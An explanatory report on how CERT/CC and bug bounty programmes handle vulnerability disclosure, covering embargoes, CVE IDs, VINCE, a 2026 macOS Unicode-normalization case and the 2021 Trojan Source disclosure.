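# Coordination centres for vulnerability disclosure: how CERT/CC and similar bodies work, and what AI flaws would require

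## How software flaws are reported, and where bug bounties stop

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone could use to break its security. People outside the company that wrote the software find many of them: academics, hobbyists, security firms and sometimes competitors. Vulnerability disclosure means informing whoever can fix the product, and then the people who use it, without helping attackers. A coordination centre is a third party that assists with this. The best-known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Its staff pass reports between those who find flaws and those who must fix them, help to settle the timing, and publish warnings. Many reports don't involve a centre, because the finder and the company can handle them on their own.

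### One report from start to finish

Suppose a researcher testing a home router notices that anyone on the same network can open its settings page without a password. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* calls the researcher the finder, and also the reporter once they tell someone about the flaw. The company that makes the router is the vendor, a term that also covers volunteers who maintain free software. The households and firms that run the router are deployers. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and CERT/CC has at various times held all of them, including coordinator.

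The reporter first needs an address to write to, which can be hard to find. Under a standard in place since 2022, a company can put its security contact in a small text file named security.txt at a fixed place on its website. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, 2025) found public disclosure programmes at half of the 40 companies in Germany's main share index in 2023 and at more than 90% in early 2025. Smaller vendors may well do worse, since these are among the country's largest companies. The paper also lists several earlier studies in which researchers could not reach the right person, or met with a hostile reaction when they did.

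A useful report describes the weakness and includes a proof of concept, a short demonstration that the flaw is real. The vendor's staff try to reproduce the flaw, decide how urgent it is relative to others in the queue, then write and test a fix. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives vendors guidance on this stage in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. It suggests that the vendor reply within, say, two to three business days, send the reporter regular updates, and let the reporter check that the fix works.

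Meanwhile, both sides agree to keep the flaw secret for a period called the embargo. This gives the vendor time to finish the repair before attackers learn of the flaw, but customers cannot guard against a flaw they don't know about. CISA warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because somebody else may find the same flaw in the meantime, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

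The flaw also needs a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID, a public identifier that lets vendor notices, scanning tools and newspaper articles refer to the same vulnerability. CVE Numbering Authorities issue these IDs, and a vendor can apply to become one and number the flaws in its own products. The vendor then releases the fix with an advisory that lists the affected versions, the severity, the remedy and, if the reporter agrees, the reporter's name. Some vendors include the fix in an ordinary update without an advisory. CERT/CC calls this a silent fix, and CISA advises against it because customers are much less likely to install an update if they haven't been told that it fixes a vulnerability. The router in the example stays open to attack until its owner installs the update.

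### Whom to tell, and when

The researcher did not have to do any of this. CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* says the centre knows of no requirement for finders to report vulnerabilities to the affected vendors.

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* sets out the options for someone who finds a flaw. The finder can tell nobody and hope that attackers never discover it, or can tell the vendor, which fixes the product and informs only its own customers. Vendors sometimes prefer this private route because it avoids bad press, and it can protect everyone if the vendor can reach every customer. Vendors usually cannot do that for a router sold in shops or for free software that anyone can download.

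In full disclosure, at the other extreme, the finder publishes everything at once, typically with working attack code and sometimes without warning the vendor. Its defenders make a serious case that it lets users take precautions immediately, other researchers check the claim, and buyers press a slow vendor to act. But attackers read the same post, and there may not yet be a fix to install.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the middle course followed in the router example, means telling the vendor privately, allowing time for a fix, then telling the public. Some finders also withhold the technical details for a while after publication, to slow down anyone trying to build an attack from the announcement. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* cites Carnegie Mellon research to support the view that neither telling everyone at once nor never telling anyone is best for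 society. CERT/CC is part of that university and coordinates disclosures itself, so it could be expected to favour the middle course. But the preference has spread well beyond CERT/CC. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, for instance, obliges suppliers operating in the EU to maintain a vulnerability disclosure policy, as CISA points out. The possibility of full disclosure probably helps CVD work, because a vendor knows that a reporter it ignores can always publish.

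### How a bug bounty works

Some people report flaws out of goodwill, but payment brings in more reports. A bug bounty is a programme in which a vendor pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities in its own products. Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, pioneered the practice in 1995, according to Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023). Google paid a record $17.1 million in 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). OpenAI now offers up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Many vendors run their programmes through a commercial platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which publishes the rules, handles the payments and sometimes sorts the reports.

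The vendor writes the rules of its bug bounty. It sets the scope, meaning which products and websites people may test and which kinds of flaw count. It also publishes a table of rewards by severity, and its own staff usually decide whether a report is valid, how severe the flaw is and how much to pay. People who report a flaw that someone else has already reported often get nothing.

The finder agrees to stay within the scope and avoid certain methods, such as knocking a service offline or copying customers' data, in exchange for a chance at the bounty. The vendor may promise safe harbour, meaning it will not take legal action against anyone who kept to the rules. Of the 24 bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 16 called programmes without safe harbour risky, and six would not consider working on one.

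The finder often also gives up some freedom to publish. Under the default setting in HackerOne's *Disclosure & Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, either side can ask to make a closed report public. If the vendor has fixed the flaw, the report becomes public after 30 days unless the vendor refuses. A report closed for another reason, such as being "not applicable", becomes public on the platform only if both sides agree. Private programmes, which finders join by invitation, can switch disclosure off altogether. A finder may still insist on coordinated disclosure despite a programme's restrictions, but HackerOne expects the finder to say so at the outset, and the vendor then no longer has to pay. CISA urges vendors to avoid non-disclosure agreements and other blanket bans on publication.

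### What bug hunters say about it

Akgul and colleagues ran three linked studies. They asked 56 bug hunters to list what helped or hindered them, then had 159 hunters rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24 people about the reasons behind their answers.

Bug hunters rated slow or missing replies as the worst problem, and 30 of the 56 named it without prompting. Disappointment with the vendor's decision came next, usually because the vendor had lowered the severity or offered less than the hunter expected. Only three people named unclear scope without prompting, but the larger group ranked it third when it was listed as an option. Ten interviewees described vague, outdated or imprecise scopes. One objected to narrow scopes on principle, because real attackers "don't have scopes, they just hit the target". Two said they might keep a finding to themselves to avoid an argument about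 whether it counted.

Limits on publication bothered hunters less than slow replies did. The researchers turned the ratings into a score for each factor. The chance that a hunter would rank one problem above another is the first score divided by the sum of the two. Slow replies scored 0.130 and limits on publication 0.041, so the model gives a chance of about 76% that a hunter would rate slow replies as the bigger problem. The survey may understate how much hunters mind limits on publication, because most of the 159 respondents probably came from a list of people who had recently had a report made public on one of the platforms. Hunters whose programmes forbid publication would be scarce on such a list. The answers also date from around 2019 and 2020, and the interview counts only illustrate the range of opinion.

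When a researcher and a vendor disagree, the bug bounty platform can mediate, but it generally cannot overrule the vendor. Eight interviewees viewed mediation negatively and five positively. Four thought the platforms favour the vendors, who pay them.

Vendors also have complaints. A fifth of the German companies that Neef and colleagues questioned responded, and they mentioned staff shortages and the uneven quality of reports. An earlier study that Neef and colleagues cite found that many invalid reports in bounty programmes were either out of scope or false alarms, which suggests that unclear rules waste time on both sides.

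### Where a bounty stops

A vendor can also take reports without paying for them. A vulnerability disclosure policy states how to report a flaw, what testing the vendor allows and what the reporter can expect in return. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' reporting rules, lists recognition and some protection from prosecution among the benefits such policies can offer. CISA treats the policy as the foundation and a bounty as optional.

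A project can stop paying for vulnerability reports and still accept them, as Node.js did. Node.js is a volunteer-run project whose software runs on many web servers. Its rewards came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a pool of donations for flaws in shared open-source software, which stopped taking submissions in 2026. According to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, the payments ended but the reporting channel, disclosure policy and response times stayed the same. Other programmes have also closed or narrowed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their bounty at the end of January, as they announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme after a surge of automated submissions, as Keverenge (2026) describes in *Google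 praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

Paid or unpaid, these arrangements are normally between a reporter and a single vendor. But suppose the faulty code in the router case were in a component that thirty other manufacturers also build into their routers. Each of these downstream vendors would have to ship an update once the component's maker had produced a fix. CERT/CC calls this a vertical supply chain. In a horizontal supply chain, many vendors have each written their own version of the same thing, such as a network protocol, and each must repair its own code. Both cases require multi-party disclosure, in which several vendors must act on the same flaw.

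The reporter's bounty claim covers only the first manufacturer's router. That company can keep all its promises by paying the reward, fixing its product and publishing an honest advisory, without finding out who else uses the component or agreeing a publication date with those thirty companies. If it publishes alone, it may leave the other companies' customers worse off, because attackers now know where to look. Individual vendors' notices may also not show the full extent of a flaw, as CERT/CC points out, so the public may never learn how many products have it. A similar problem arose in 2021 with Trojan Source, a flaw common to the tools of many programming languages.

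Bounties also don't help when a vendor fails to respond, because that vendor either runs the bounty or has never set one up. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* warns reporters that they are unlikely to persuade a vendor to create a bounty in the middle of a case. If the vendor is known for threatening people, it suggests publishing independently, perhaps anonymously, or asking a coordinator to act as a neutral party or to relay the report without the reporter's name.

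Without a coordination centre, a conscientious vendor may still contact the others, and a persistent reporter may write thirty emails, but a bounty does not oblige either of them to do so. CERT/CC's *Coordinator* adds that bounties encourage people to send reports to vendors but "do not inherently create the internal plumbing necessary to respond". Coordination centres exist to handle disputes, unanswered reports and cases that involve many vendors, although their capacity is limited and they have to choose which cases to accept.

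### The founding of CERT/CC

CERT/CC was set up after an emergency in 1988, about seven years before Netscape's bounty. On 2 November, the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a Cornell graduate student, began spreading across the internet through four weaknesses. It hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal (2015). No organisation was responsible for responding. People at MIT, Berkeley and Utah took the program apart, while William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, computer scientists at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), helped to check the fixes and pass them on. According to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*, the network was so clogged that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Scherlis and Squires then recommended a permanent team, and on 14 November DARPA's deputy director for research agreed with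 the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon, to start one there. In its announcement that December, DARPA (1988) argued that the computers and networks in use were too varied for any single organisation to keep enough expertise in-house to respond alone. It tasked the new team with coordinating experts in an emergency and made it the research community's focal point for "identification and repair of security vulnerabilities".

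## What a coordination centre does with a report

DARPA founded CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon to respond to emergencies. Its coordinators now also handle individual reports, mostly awkward ones. These include disputes, unanswered reports, and cases in which the reporter or vendor has never handled a disclosure before, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

In the router example, the faulty component is also used in products from thirty other manufacturers. The researcher has written to the component's maker twice. After two weeks without an answer, the researcher reports the flaw to CERT/CC.

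### The report comes in

CERT/CC recommends that researchers try the vendor first and check whether a non-disclosure agreement with an employer or client covers the finding. To report to CERT/CC, the researcher fills in the Vulnerability Reporting Form on its website and receives a confirmation email with a tracking number. According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, the report is then "pending". The coordinators can post questions on it, and the researcher can add files and comments. The coordinators typically reply within 24 to 48 hours, although elsewhere CERT/CC tells users to allow three days. Deciding whether to take the case can take longer. Reports about US government websites go to CISA.

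A reporter can send the form without an account on VINCE, the web platform CERT/CC has used for its cases since 2020, but only account holders can follow a case or talk to the vendors. If the form has no contact details either, the coordinators can't ask the reporter for help when a vendor can't reproduce the flaw. CERT/CC's *For Reporters* suggests that people who want to hide their identity open an account under a pseudonym with a temporary email address, since the other participants see only a display name.

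### Which reports CERT/CC accepts

When the coordinators decide whether to take a case, CERT/CC has them consider whether:

- the vendor has not replied, or has stopped replying, typically for about two weeks
- the vendor has fixed a critical flaw without clearly documenting the fix
- several vendors have the flaw, and one reporter would struggle to coordinate them all
- the flaw could do national or worldwide damage, for example in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses
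- the reporter and the vendor would benefit from a mediator
- the reporter wants to stay anonymous.

CERT/CC has a good chance of accepting the router case because one vendor hasn't responded and many others are affected. But it turns down even high-quality reports when its staff lack the time. It sets priorities using the "environmental" score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a severity scale from 0 to 10. This score takes account of how widely people use the product, so a serious flaw in a program with few users will often get lower priority. This is a defensible way to ration staff time, but it can leave a factory that relies on such a program without help. CERT/CC's guidance still refers to version 2 of the scale, which dates from 2007, so the scoring may have changed since.

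Staff may also decline a report that lacks a proof of concept or a proposed patch. They generally decline requests for only a CVE ID, or only a published warning about a flaw that others have already coordinated, because CERT/CC typically provides these only for cases it takes an active part in.

CERT/CC marks a declined report "closed", the same status it gives a finished case. The reporter can ask CERT/CC to reconsider by adding a comment, for instance with new technical details or news that the vendor has stopped cooperating. Otherwise, CERT/CC encourages the reporter to try the vendor again and, if that fails, to consider publishing independently on a blog or mailing list. It asks reporters who publish to give users enough information to protect themselves but to leave out a full proof of concept.

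If the coordinators accept the report, its status changes to "open" and the case gets a number beginning with VU#.

### Checking the claim

CERT/CC's staff try to verify a report before they decide whether to take it, but the vendor does much of the checking. CERT/CC asks each vendor whether the vulnerability is real and, if not, why not. It also asks whether a recent or upcoming release deals with the problem, when to expect a fix if none does, and what more the vendor needs to know. If the reporter and the vendor disagree, CERT/CC may be able to test the product, though it doesn't promise to.

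CISA's own cases get more technical support. A team at Idaho National Laboratory handles disclosures for the agency, and its leader describes the process in a set of slides, *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (Bean, 2026). Analysts first search existing CVE IDs and old cases to check that the flaw is new. They then ask the vendor to validate the claim and, if necessary, have a laboratory assess the technical impact. The laboratory can also test a patch or workaround when the vendor or researcher won't cooperate. If no patch is possible, the team prepares other protective measures to publish with the warning. It prefers the vendor's recommendations but uses the researcher's and the laboratory's if the vendor provides none.

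The maker of the router's component has said nothing, so a centre that cannot test the component itself has to rely on the researcher's proof of concept or ask one of the thirty manufacturers to reproduce the flaw.

### Finding the vendors

The researcher knows of one component maker and perhaps a few of the manufacturers. The coordinators need a working security contact at every one of them. The component maker may not know all the manufacturers, even if it eventually replies.

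For its first few decades, CERT/CC kept its own collection of contacts and encryption keys. According to CERT/CC's *Contact Management*, its scripts generated a separate encrypted email to each vendor, and the centre could introduce two vendors to each other if both wanted to collaborate. CERT/CC compares this arrangement to a wheel, with the centre as the hub and each vendor at the end of a spoke. The arrangement kept every vendor's affairs private and worked well for small cases. But with thirty vendors, the coordinators had to hold thirty separate conversations about the same flaw, and CERT/CC found that this did not scale.

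In VINCE, the reporter, the vendors and the coordinators instead share one discussion. Staff still make some of the first contacts by hand, but vendors now keep their own contact details up to date. The emailed invitation contains almost no detail. For example, CERT/CC's *New Case Available* (2023) tells the recipient that there is new information about a vulnerability that may affect their products and asks them to log in or create an account, without naming a product or describing the flaw. A copy is in the public archive of a mailing list at LibrePlanet, a free-software community, so any details in it would have become public too.

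A vendor needs an account to see the report in VINCE. CERT/CC's *For Vendors* says that if email to a user bounces permanently, staff disable the account immediately in case that person has left the company. A vendor with only one registered user could lose access to a case this way. A vendor that hears about a case from someone already in it can ask the coordinators for access.

Sometimes nobody can list every vendor, so CERT/CC relies on publication to identify the rest, even though the news will surprise some of them.

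### Who can see what

VINCE makes coordination faster partly by giving the participants less privacy from one another. The table follows CERT/CC's guidance for vendors and reporters.

| Item in VINCE | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| The original report, once CERT/CC accepts it | Everyone in the case |
| Posts in the case discussion | Everyone in the case, including people who join later |
| A user's private message to CERT/CC | That user and CERT/CC's analysts |
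| CERT/CC's private message to a vendor | The analysts and all of that vendor's registered users |
| A vendor's status and statement before publication | The coordinators, unless the vendor chooses to share them |
| A vendor's status and statement after publication | The public |

Participants other than the coordinators cannot message one another privately. A manufacturer therefore has to discuss the flaw in front of its rivals and the reporter, or go through the coordinators as it did when cases were handled by email. By default, every registered user at a company can open all of its cases, though the company's administrator can restrict this.

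VINCE also removed the need for PGP, which CERT/CC used to encrypt email. An email encrypted with PGP is unreadable without the right key, even to someone who breaks into the mail server. VINCE instead relies on account controls and on HTTPS, which protects data as it travels between the user and the website, so participants must trust whoever runs the server to keep intruders out of the stored cases.

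### The 45-day deadline

The coordinators plan from the outset to publish. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC makes a vulnerability public 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendors have a patch. The rule took effect on 9 October 2000, and today's policy states the 45 days in the same words as the original announcement (CERT/CC, 2000). In its description of the process, CERT/CC instead counts from its first attempt to contact the vendor, which makes little difference if the coordinators pass the report on quickly.

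CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or if the threat is especially serious. It allows more time when the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It negotiates dates with vendors and bases the final decision on the best interests of "the community overall", a criterion broad enough to justify almost any date.

CERT/CC thinks its 45-day deadline is already tough for a large organisation to meet, and that a shorter one wouldn't realistically help. It also argues that if a centre waited indefinitely for a patch, finders would lose patience and publish on their own to force the vendor to act. This argument rests on CERT/CC's experience, and the policy cites no figures.

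In the router case, CERT/CC would try to alert the thirty manufacturers before the deadline, send the component's maker a reminder, and then publish. A vendor that cooperates but runs late may get an extension. If a vendor replies at first and then goes quiet, CERT/CC's rule of thumb is to consider it unresponsive once an agreed date has passed and it has been silent for at least two weeks. If nobody set a date, the threshold is six weeks since the vendor's last reply. When negotiating a date, Bean's team also allows time for the fix to reach customers.

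Thirty vendors will probably need longer than one to prepare their updates, but each extra vendor makes a leak more likely, so CERT/CC suggests considering a shorter embargo for cases with many vendors. If the flaw leaks, or someone finds evidence that attackers are using it, CERT/CC considers the embargo over and wants everyone to publish whatever advice they have.

CERT/CC generally gives early notice to anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including people outside the affected companies. These can be outside experts, its sponsors, and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk, and often include vendors whose products turn out not to have the flaw. CERT/CC points out that when a flaw affects basic internet services, coordinators may also have to work with the large organisations that run them, because people need a working internet to download the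 fix.

### The CVE ID and the draft note

Before publication, someone has to assign the CVE ID. CERT/CC prefers vendors to assign IDs for flaws in their own products if they have the authority to do so. It assigns the ID itself when no affected vendor has that authority, when a vendor declines or is unable to use it, or when several vendors are affected and waiting to decide who should assign the ID would delay the case. Whoever assigns the ID also writes the public CVE record. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds its own entry, with details such as a severity score. CERT/CC passes on the IDs it assigns even if it never publishes its own warning.

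CERT/CC's warning, called a vulnerability note, explains the flaw, its possible consequences and what users can do, and lists the vendors CERT/CC has contacted. CERT/CC typically shares a draft with the vendors and the reporter one to two weeks before publication. They can comment in the shared discussion or write to the coordinators privately. The coordinators may still decide not to publish at this stage.

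Each vendor can also supply a statement, which CERT/CC copies into the note word for word, even when the vendor disputes the finding. If the coordinators disagree with the vendor, they can add their own comment below it.

### "Affected", "not affected" and "unknown"

The note lists each vendor with one of three statuses. "Affected" means that at least one of the vendor's products has the flaw or used to have it. A vendor should choose this status even if it has already fixed the product, no longer supports it, or has decided not to fix it. CERT/CC reasons that people may still be running the old version and need to know.

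The status "not affected" is for vendors whose products never had the flaw and who are reasonably confident that no current or former customer could be at risk. CERT/CC adds that this status is very hard to justify if the vendor recommends that its customers do anything in response, even just review their exposure.

A vendor listed as "unknown" may still be investigating, or it may define vulnerabilities differently and prefer to refer readers to its own advisory. Vendors that never reply can also be listed this way, so readers can't tell from the label whether a company is working on the problem.

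On the agreed date, CERT/CC publishes the note, and the vendor and the reporter typically publish their own advisories. Vendors can change their status or statement afterwards, and the note shows the change as soon as CERT/CC approves it.

### What VINCE-NT changes

On 17 September 2026, CISA launched VINCE-NT (for "New Technology"), a replacement for VINCE that the agency hosts itself. People who report vulnerabilities to CISA should now use the new system (Poireault, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, 2026). CISA planned to move active cases to it over the following weeks and have a coordinator tell participants the date. Inactive cases stay on the old platform, so vendors still have to look up old discussions there.

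A vendor is now called a "supplier", a product is a "component", and finders and researchers are all "reporters". CISA also advertises a clearer reporting form, built-in tools for secure messages and files, and more automation in publishing advisories. French (2026) asked the agency for details of the automation and the security improvements but had received no answer when *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* was published.

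The change to the statuses may matter more to readers of the warnings. According to French, VINCE-NT supports status information closer to the format of CVE records and to the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard for advisories that software can read. CSAF has separate labels for products that have a fix and products still under investigation. If suppliers use these labels, readers could tell whether a company has fixed its product, and whether it is still investigating or has not responded.

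### A case from 2026: VU#604762

CERT/CC was still publishing notes in the old format two months after the launch. On 16 November 2026, it released *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (VU#604762). Tomas Illuminati, a security researcher, had reported the flaw.

The flaw involves letters that a computer can store in more than one way, such as "é", which can be a single character or a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. APFS, the standard file system on Macs, treats both versions as the same file name. But some programs compare names byte by byte and treat them as different. If a user has blocked such a program from opening a certain file, an attacker can request the file using the other version of its name. The program finds no match on its list of forbidden names, and the Mac opens the file.

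Several projects had made this mistake separately, so each had to repair its own code. Deno, which runs programs written in JavaScript, could open files the user had told it to block. Setuptools, which packages Python code for distribution, could include a file the developer had excluded, perhaps one containing secrets. If the developer then uploaded the package to the public registry, the upload could not be undone. The Japanese news report *Macのファイル名の「書き方の違い」で除外設定をすり抜け Denoやsetuptoolsなどに欠陥* (日本時事新聞, 2026) lists severity scores of 7.3 for Deno, 6.1 for setuptools and 5.5 for go-slug, a component used with the infrastructure tool Terraform. According to the report, attackers must be able to tamper with files or software on the machine and cannot exploit the flaw directly over a network. CERT/CC probably took the case more because of the number of vendors than because of the severity.

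These dates come from the note and from 日本時事新聞.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 May | CERT/CC notifies Apple |
| 27 May | CERT/CC notifies Apache Commons and the Apache Software Foundation; Deno publishes its own advisory |
| 10 June | CERT/CC notifies the Dart programming language project |
| 11 June | Apache Commons responds, rejecting the report |
| 16 June | Apple responds |
| 26 June | CERT/CC notifies Deno's developers |
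| 4 July | Setuptools publishes its advisory and a fixed version |
| 15 November | The maintainers of libarchive, a library for packing and unpacking files, are still reviewing a fix that Illuminati proposed |
| 16 November | CERT/CC publishes the note |

CERT/CC published 180 days after it notified Apple, four times the default period. The note gives no reason for the delay, though the number of separate repairs may account for some of it. The embargo kept little secret after 27 May, when Deno published an advisory describing the mismatch between its own comparisons and the Mac's. Anyone who read the advisory could have looked for the same mistake in other programs.

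CERT/CC notified Deno's developers a month after they had published that advisory. According to the note, the developers had dealt with the flaw through the reporter and GitHub's advisory system, whereas CERT/CC helped coordinate the setuptools case. CERT/CC added little for Deno's users, but it approached other projects that might have made the same mistake and brought the separate flaws together in one warning with general advice for developers. The note lists four of the flaws under their own headings with their CVE IDs, and includes another tracking number, VU#604762.8, for the same type of flaw elsewhere.

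The vendor list has 15 entries, but 日本時事新聞 found that most of them, including Docker and Node.js, were still marked "unknown" on the day of publication. Deno's developers are also listed as "unknown", even for the flaw they had fixed in their own product. Under CERT/CC's definitions, their status should be "affected". Anyone who filtered the list that day to show only affected vendors would have missed Deno.

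Apple is listed as "not affected", but the detailed entry shows that it gave this answer only for the libarchive flaw, left the other four items at "unknown" and offered no explanation. But when Illuminati tried macOS's built-in unpacking tool, which uses libarchive, the tool replaced a file he had told it to exclude and reported no error. Apple may have had a reason to discount this, such as a different view of what counts as a vulnerability, though CERT/CC's guidance would then point to "affected" or "unknown".

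CERT/CC's warning in the note is also broader than what Illuminati's test demonstrated. CERT/CC warns that an attacker could overwrite files anywhere the program has permission to write, and gives a system password file as an example. In the test, the Mac's own tool overwrote files only inside the folder where it was unpacking the archive. The test result doesn't rule out the worse outcome in other programs.

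CERT/CC's main advice to users was to update to the latest version. Updating could not fix the problem for libarchive users, because the fix was still under review. CERT/CC's policy doesn't require it to wait for a patch, and it had already waited almost six months, longer than most finders would.

### What a centre cannot do

Apache Commons rejected the report because it believed any fault would lie in code that used its library. It offered to work on a feature that would make the mistake easier to avoid. CERT/CC published this reply in full but could do little more, since it cannot order a vendor to fix a product or accept that a flaw exists. It also cannot make a vendor investigate, as the many "unknown" entries show.

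Publication is the centre's main means of pressure. CERT/CC remarks that hard-to-reach vendors often become easier to reach after a vulnerability or two has been published without their involvement. That seems plausible for a company with a reputation to protect, but publication is less likely to work on a router maker that has gone out of business or a volunteer who has abandoned a project.

CERT/CC can't force anyone to keep a vulnerability secret. Reporters agree when they submit a report that CERT/CC has the final say over its own coordination and what appears on its website, but CERT/CC regards them as the owners of the information, free to publish it at any time. Vendors can't hold CERT/CC to an embargo either, because it considers an embargo a courtesy unless the parties have signed a binding agreement. Companies that share a component could sign one, but CERT/CC doubts that getting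 all of them to sign is often feasible. If someone leaks the information, CERT/CC advises against punishing them, though the others may refuse to work with them again.

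## The Trojan Source disclosure: bounty programmes and CERT/CC handling the same flaw

In 2021, bug bounty programmes and CERT/CC handled the same flaw, Trojan Source, at the same time. Its finders, two computer scientists at the University of Cambridge, reported it to firms and open-source projects, some with bounties and some without, and asked CERT/CC for help about halfway through the disclosure. Boucher and Anderson's *Talking Trojan* (2022) treats the episode as a natural experiment, a comparison that arose without anyone designing it. Many vendors received much the same report within a few months, so differences in their responses probably had more to do with the vendors than with the flaw. The fullest account is in Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024).

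### What Trojan Source was

English runs from left to right, and Hebrew and Arabic from right to left. Text that mixes the two directions can contain invisible control characters that set its display order. The researchers found that an attacker could use these characters to make a program look different to a person than to a compiler, the software that turns code into instructions a machine can run. Compilers generally ignore control characters inside comments or quoted text, but the programmer's editor applies them and rearranges the line on the screen.

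Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source* describes a short program that appears to take 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100. A command that ends the operation early looks like part of a comment, but the computer runs it before reaching the subtraction, so the balance stays at 100. An attacker could submit code like this to an open-source project, and a careful reviewer might approve it.

The flaw affected several kinds of product. Compilers accepted the characters that rearranged the text, and editors and code repository websites such as GitHub displayed the result without a warning. A fix to either the compilers or the display tools could block the attack, so each group of vendors could leave the work to the other.

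Almost every programming language that the researchers tested was open to the attack, and the most common editors gave no sign of it. Even so, Security Boulevard's *‘Trojan Source’ Makes Scary Headlines—But it’s Not New* (2021) dismissed the research as overblown. It had a point about novelty, since attackers had already used the same characters to disguise the names of harmful email attachments. It also placed the problem in editors, not compilers. Vendors could reasonably disagree about whose flaw it was, which made it a harder test of the reporting system than an ordinary bug.

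### Ninety-nine days

The researchers wrote a two-page summary with suggested defences and began sending it out a month after they had the idea. The dates come from Boucher's thesis.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June 2021 | The researchers think of the attack |
| 25 July | They send the first report |
| 4 August | They finish notifying an initial 13 companies and open-source organisations |
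| 9 September | They report the flaw to CERT/CC, which accepts the case the same day |
| 18 October | They obtain two CVE IDs and notify a private mailing list for makers of operating systems |
| 1 November | They publish |
| 5 January 2022 | The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the main standard for digital text, proposes a working group on the problem |

CERT/CC joined on day 46 of a 99-day embargo. That left 53 days, slightly more than the 45 it normally allows, but the vendors it brought in had about half as long to prepare as the first recipient.

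The list of vendors eventually grew from 13 to 19, though the researchers' two accounts differ on how many CERT/CC added. According to the thesis, CERT/CC's additions brought the total to 19. Boucher and Anderson write that they contacted 19 vendors themselves and CERT/CC added three more, which would make 22. The thesis also mentions further reports that the researchers sent as they learned of more affected products, so CERT/CC can't have supplied all six extra names. It probably added about three.

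The embargo mostly held. In October, GitHub searched more than a billion changes to public code for signs of the attack. Among the results, the researchers found two cases where recipients of the confidential report had tried the technique in public before the release date.

### Outsourced and in-house reporting desks

Five of the first 13 recipients took reports through an outsourced platform, four on HackerOne and one on Bugcrowd. The other eight took reports directly. Four had a web form, three asked for encrypted email and one accepted ordinary email.

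The outsourced platforms often replied within a few hours, but Boucher found the quality of the replies low, and the platforms quickly closed many of the reports as harmless. Their staff mostly look for familiar types of flaw that are easy to demonstrate. An engineer later told the researchers that clients find it hard to define a scope, and a new type of flaw is unlikely to be in one. The researchers got round this by asking on the platform's message board for a full-time employee of the client to look at the report. Employees who did so typically agreed that the flaw was relevant.

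On several occasions, companies with their own process for receiving reports also ignored them or let them stall. The researchers then wrote to people they already knew at the company, which usually worked. A finder without such contacts would have had a harder time.

The bounty programmes that rejected the Trojan Source report may have been applying their rules correctly. A researcher writing for the security company Tripwire described sending reports to bounty programmes only to coordinate disclosure, and saying they expected no payment. Some programmes replied only that the domain was ineligible for a bounty and that the report was closed. Even a willing bounty manager has to find out who in the company is responsible for the affected product. *The platformization of cybersecurity*, a study based on 13 interviews with bounty managers, identifies this as one of the main extra tasks of running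 a programme. Trojan Source made it harder because a company could have separate teams for compilers, editors and repositories, each with grounds to pass the report on.

Of the 19 vendors, seven used an outsourced platform and 11 had a bounty programme, and the thesis gives a correlation of 0.65 between the two. These figures imply that all seven vendors with an outsourced platform also had a bounty programme, compared with four of the other 12. This part of the experiment therefore can't show whether outsourcing caused the poor replies or whether a team set up to judge bounty claims would have given them anyway.

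### Who paid

Five of the 11 bounty programmes paid for the report: $525, $1,337, $1,370, $3,000 and $5,000, or $11,232 in total. Two of the five had refused at first. All five were among the original 13 recipients, and the two programmes notified later paid nothing.

Firms were more likely than nonprofit projects to pay bounties, with a correlation of 0.46 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Boucher calls this a strong indicator, but 19 vendors are too few to support that. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.76, so the true relationship could be anything from negligible to very strong. The result is also unsurprising, because organisations without a bounty programme don't pay bounties.

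### Who fixed it

All 19 vendors confirmed receiving the report, and nine committed to releasing a patch. The responses Boucher describes show no clear split between firms and nonprofits in who made that commitment.

| Maintainer | Product | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab (repositories) | All made the control characters visible; GitHub also added a warning banner |
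| Firm | Visual Studio Code (editor) | Highlights the characters in red |
| Firms | Visual Studio and Sublime Text (editors) | Ignore the characters, a partial fix |
| Firm | Java (language) | Closed the report as "Not a Bug" |
| Firms | Go and C# (languages) | Made no commitment |
| Open-source project | Rust (language) | Released a compiler warning on publication day |
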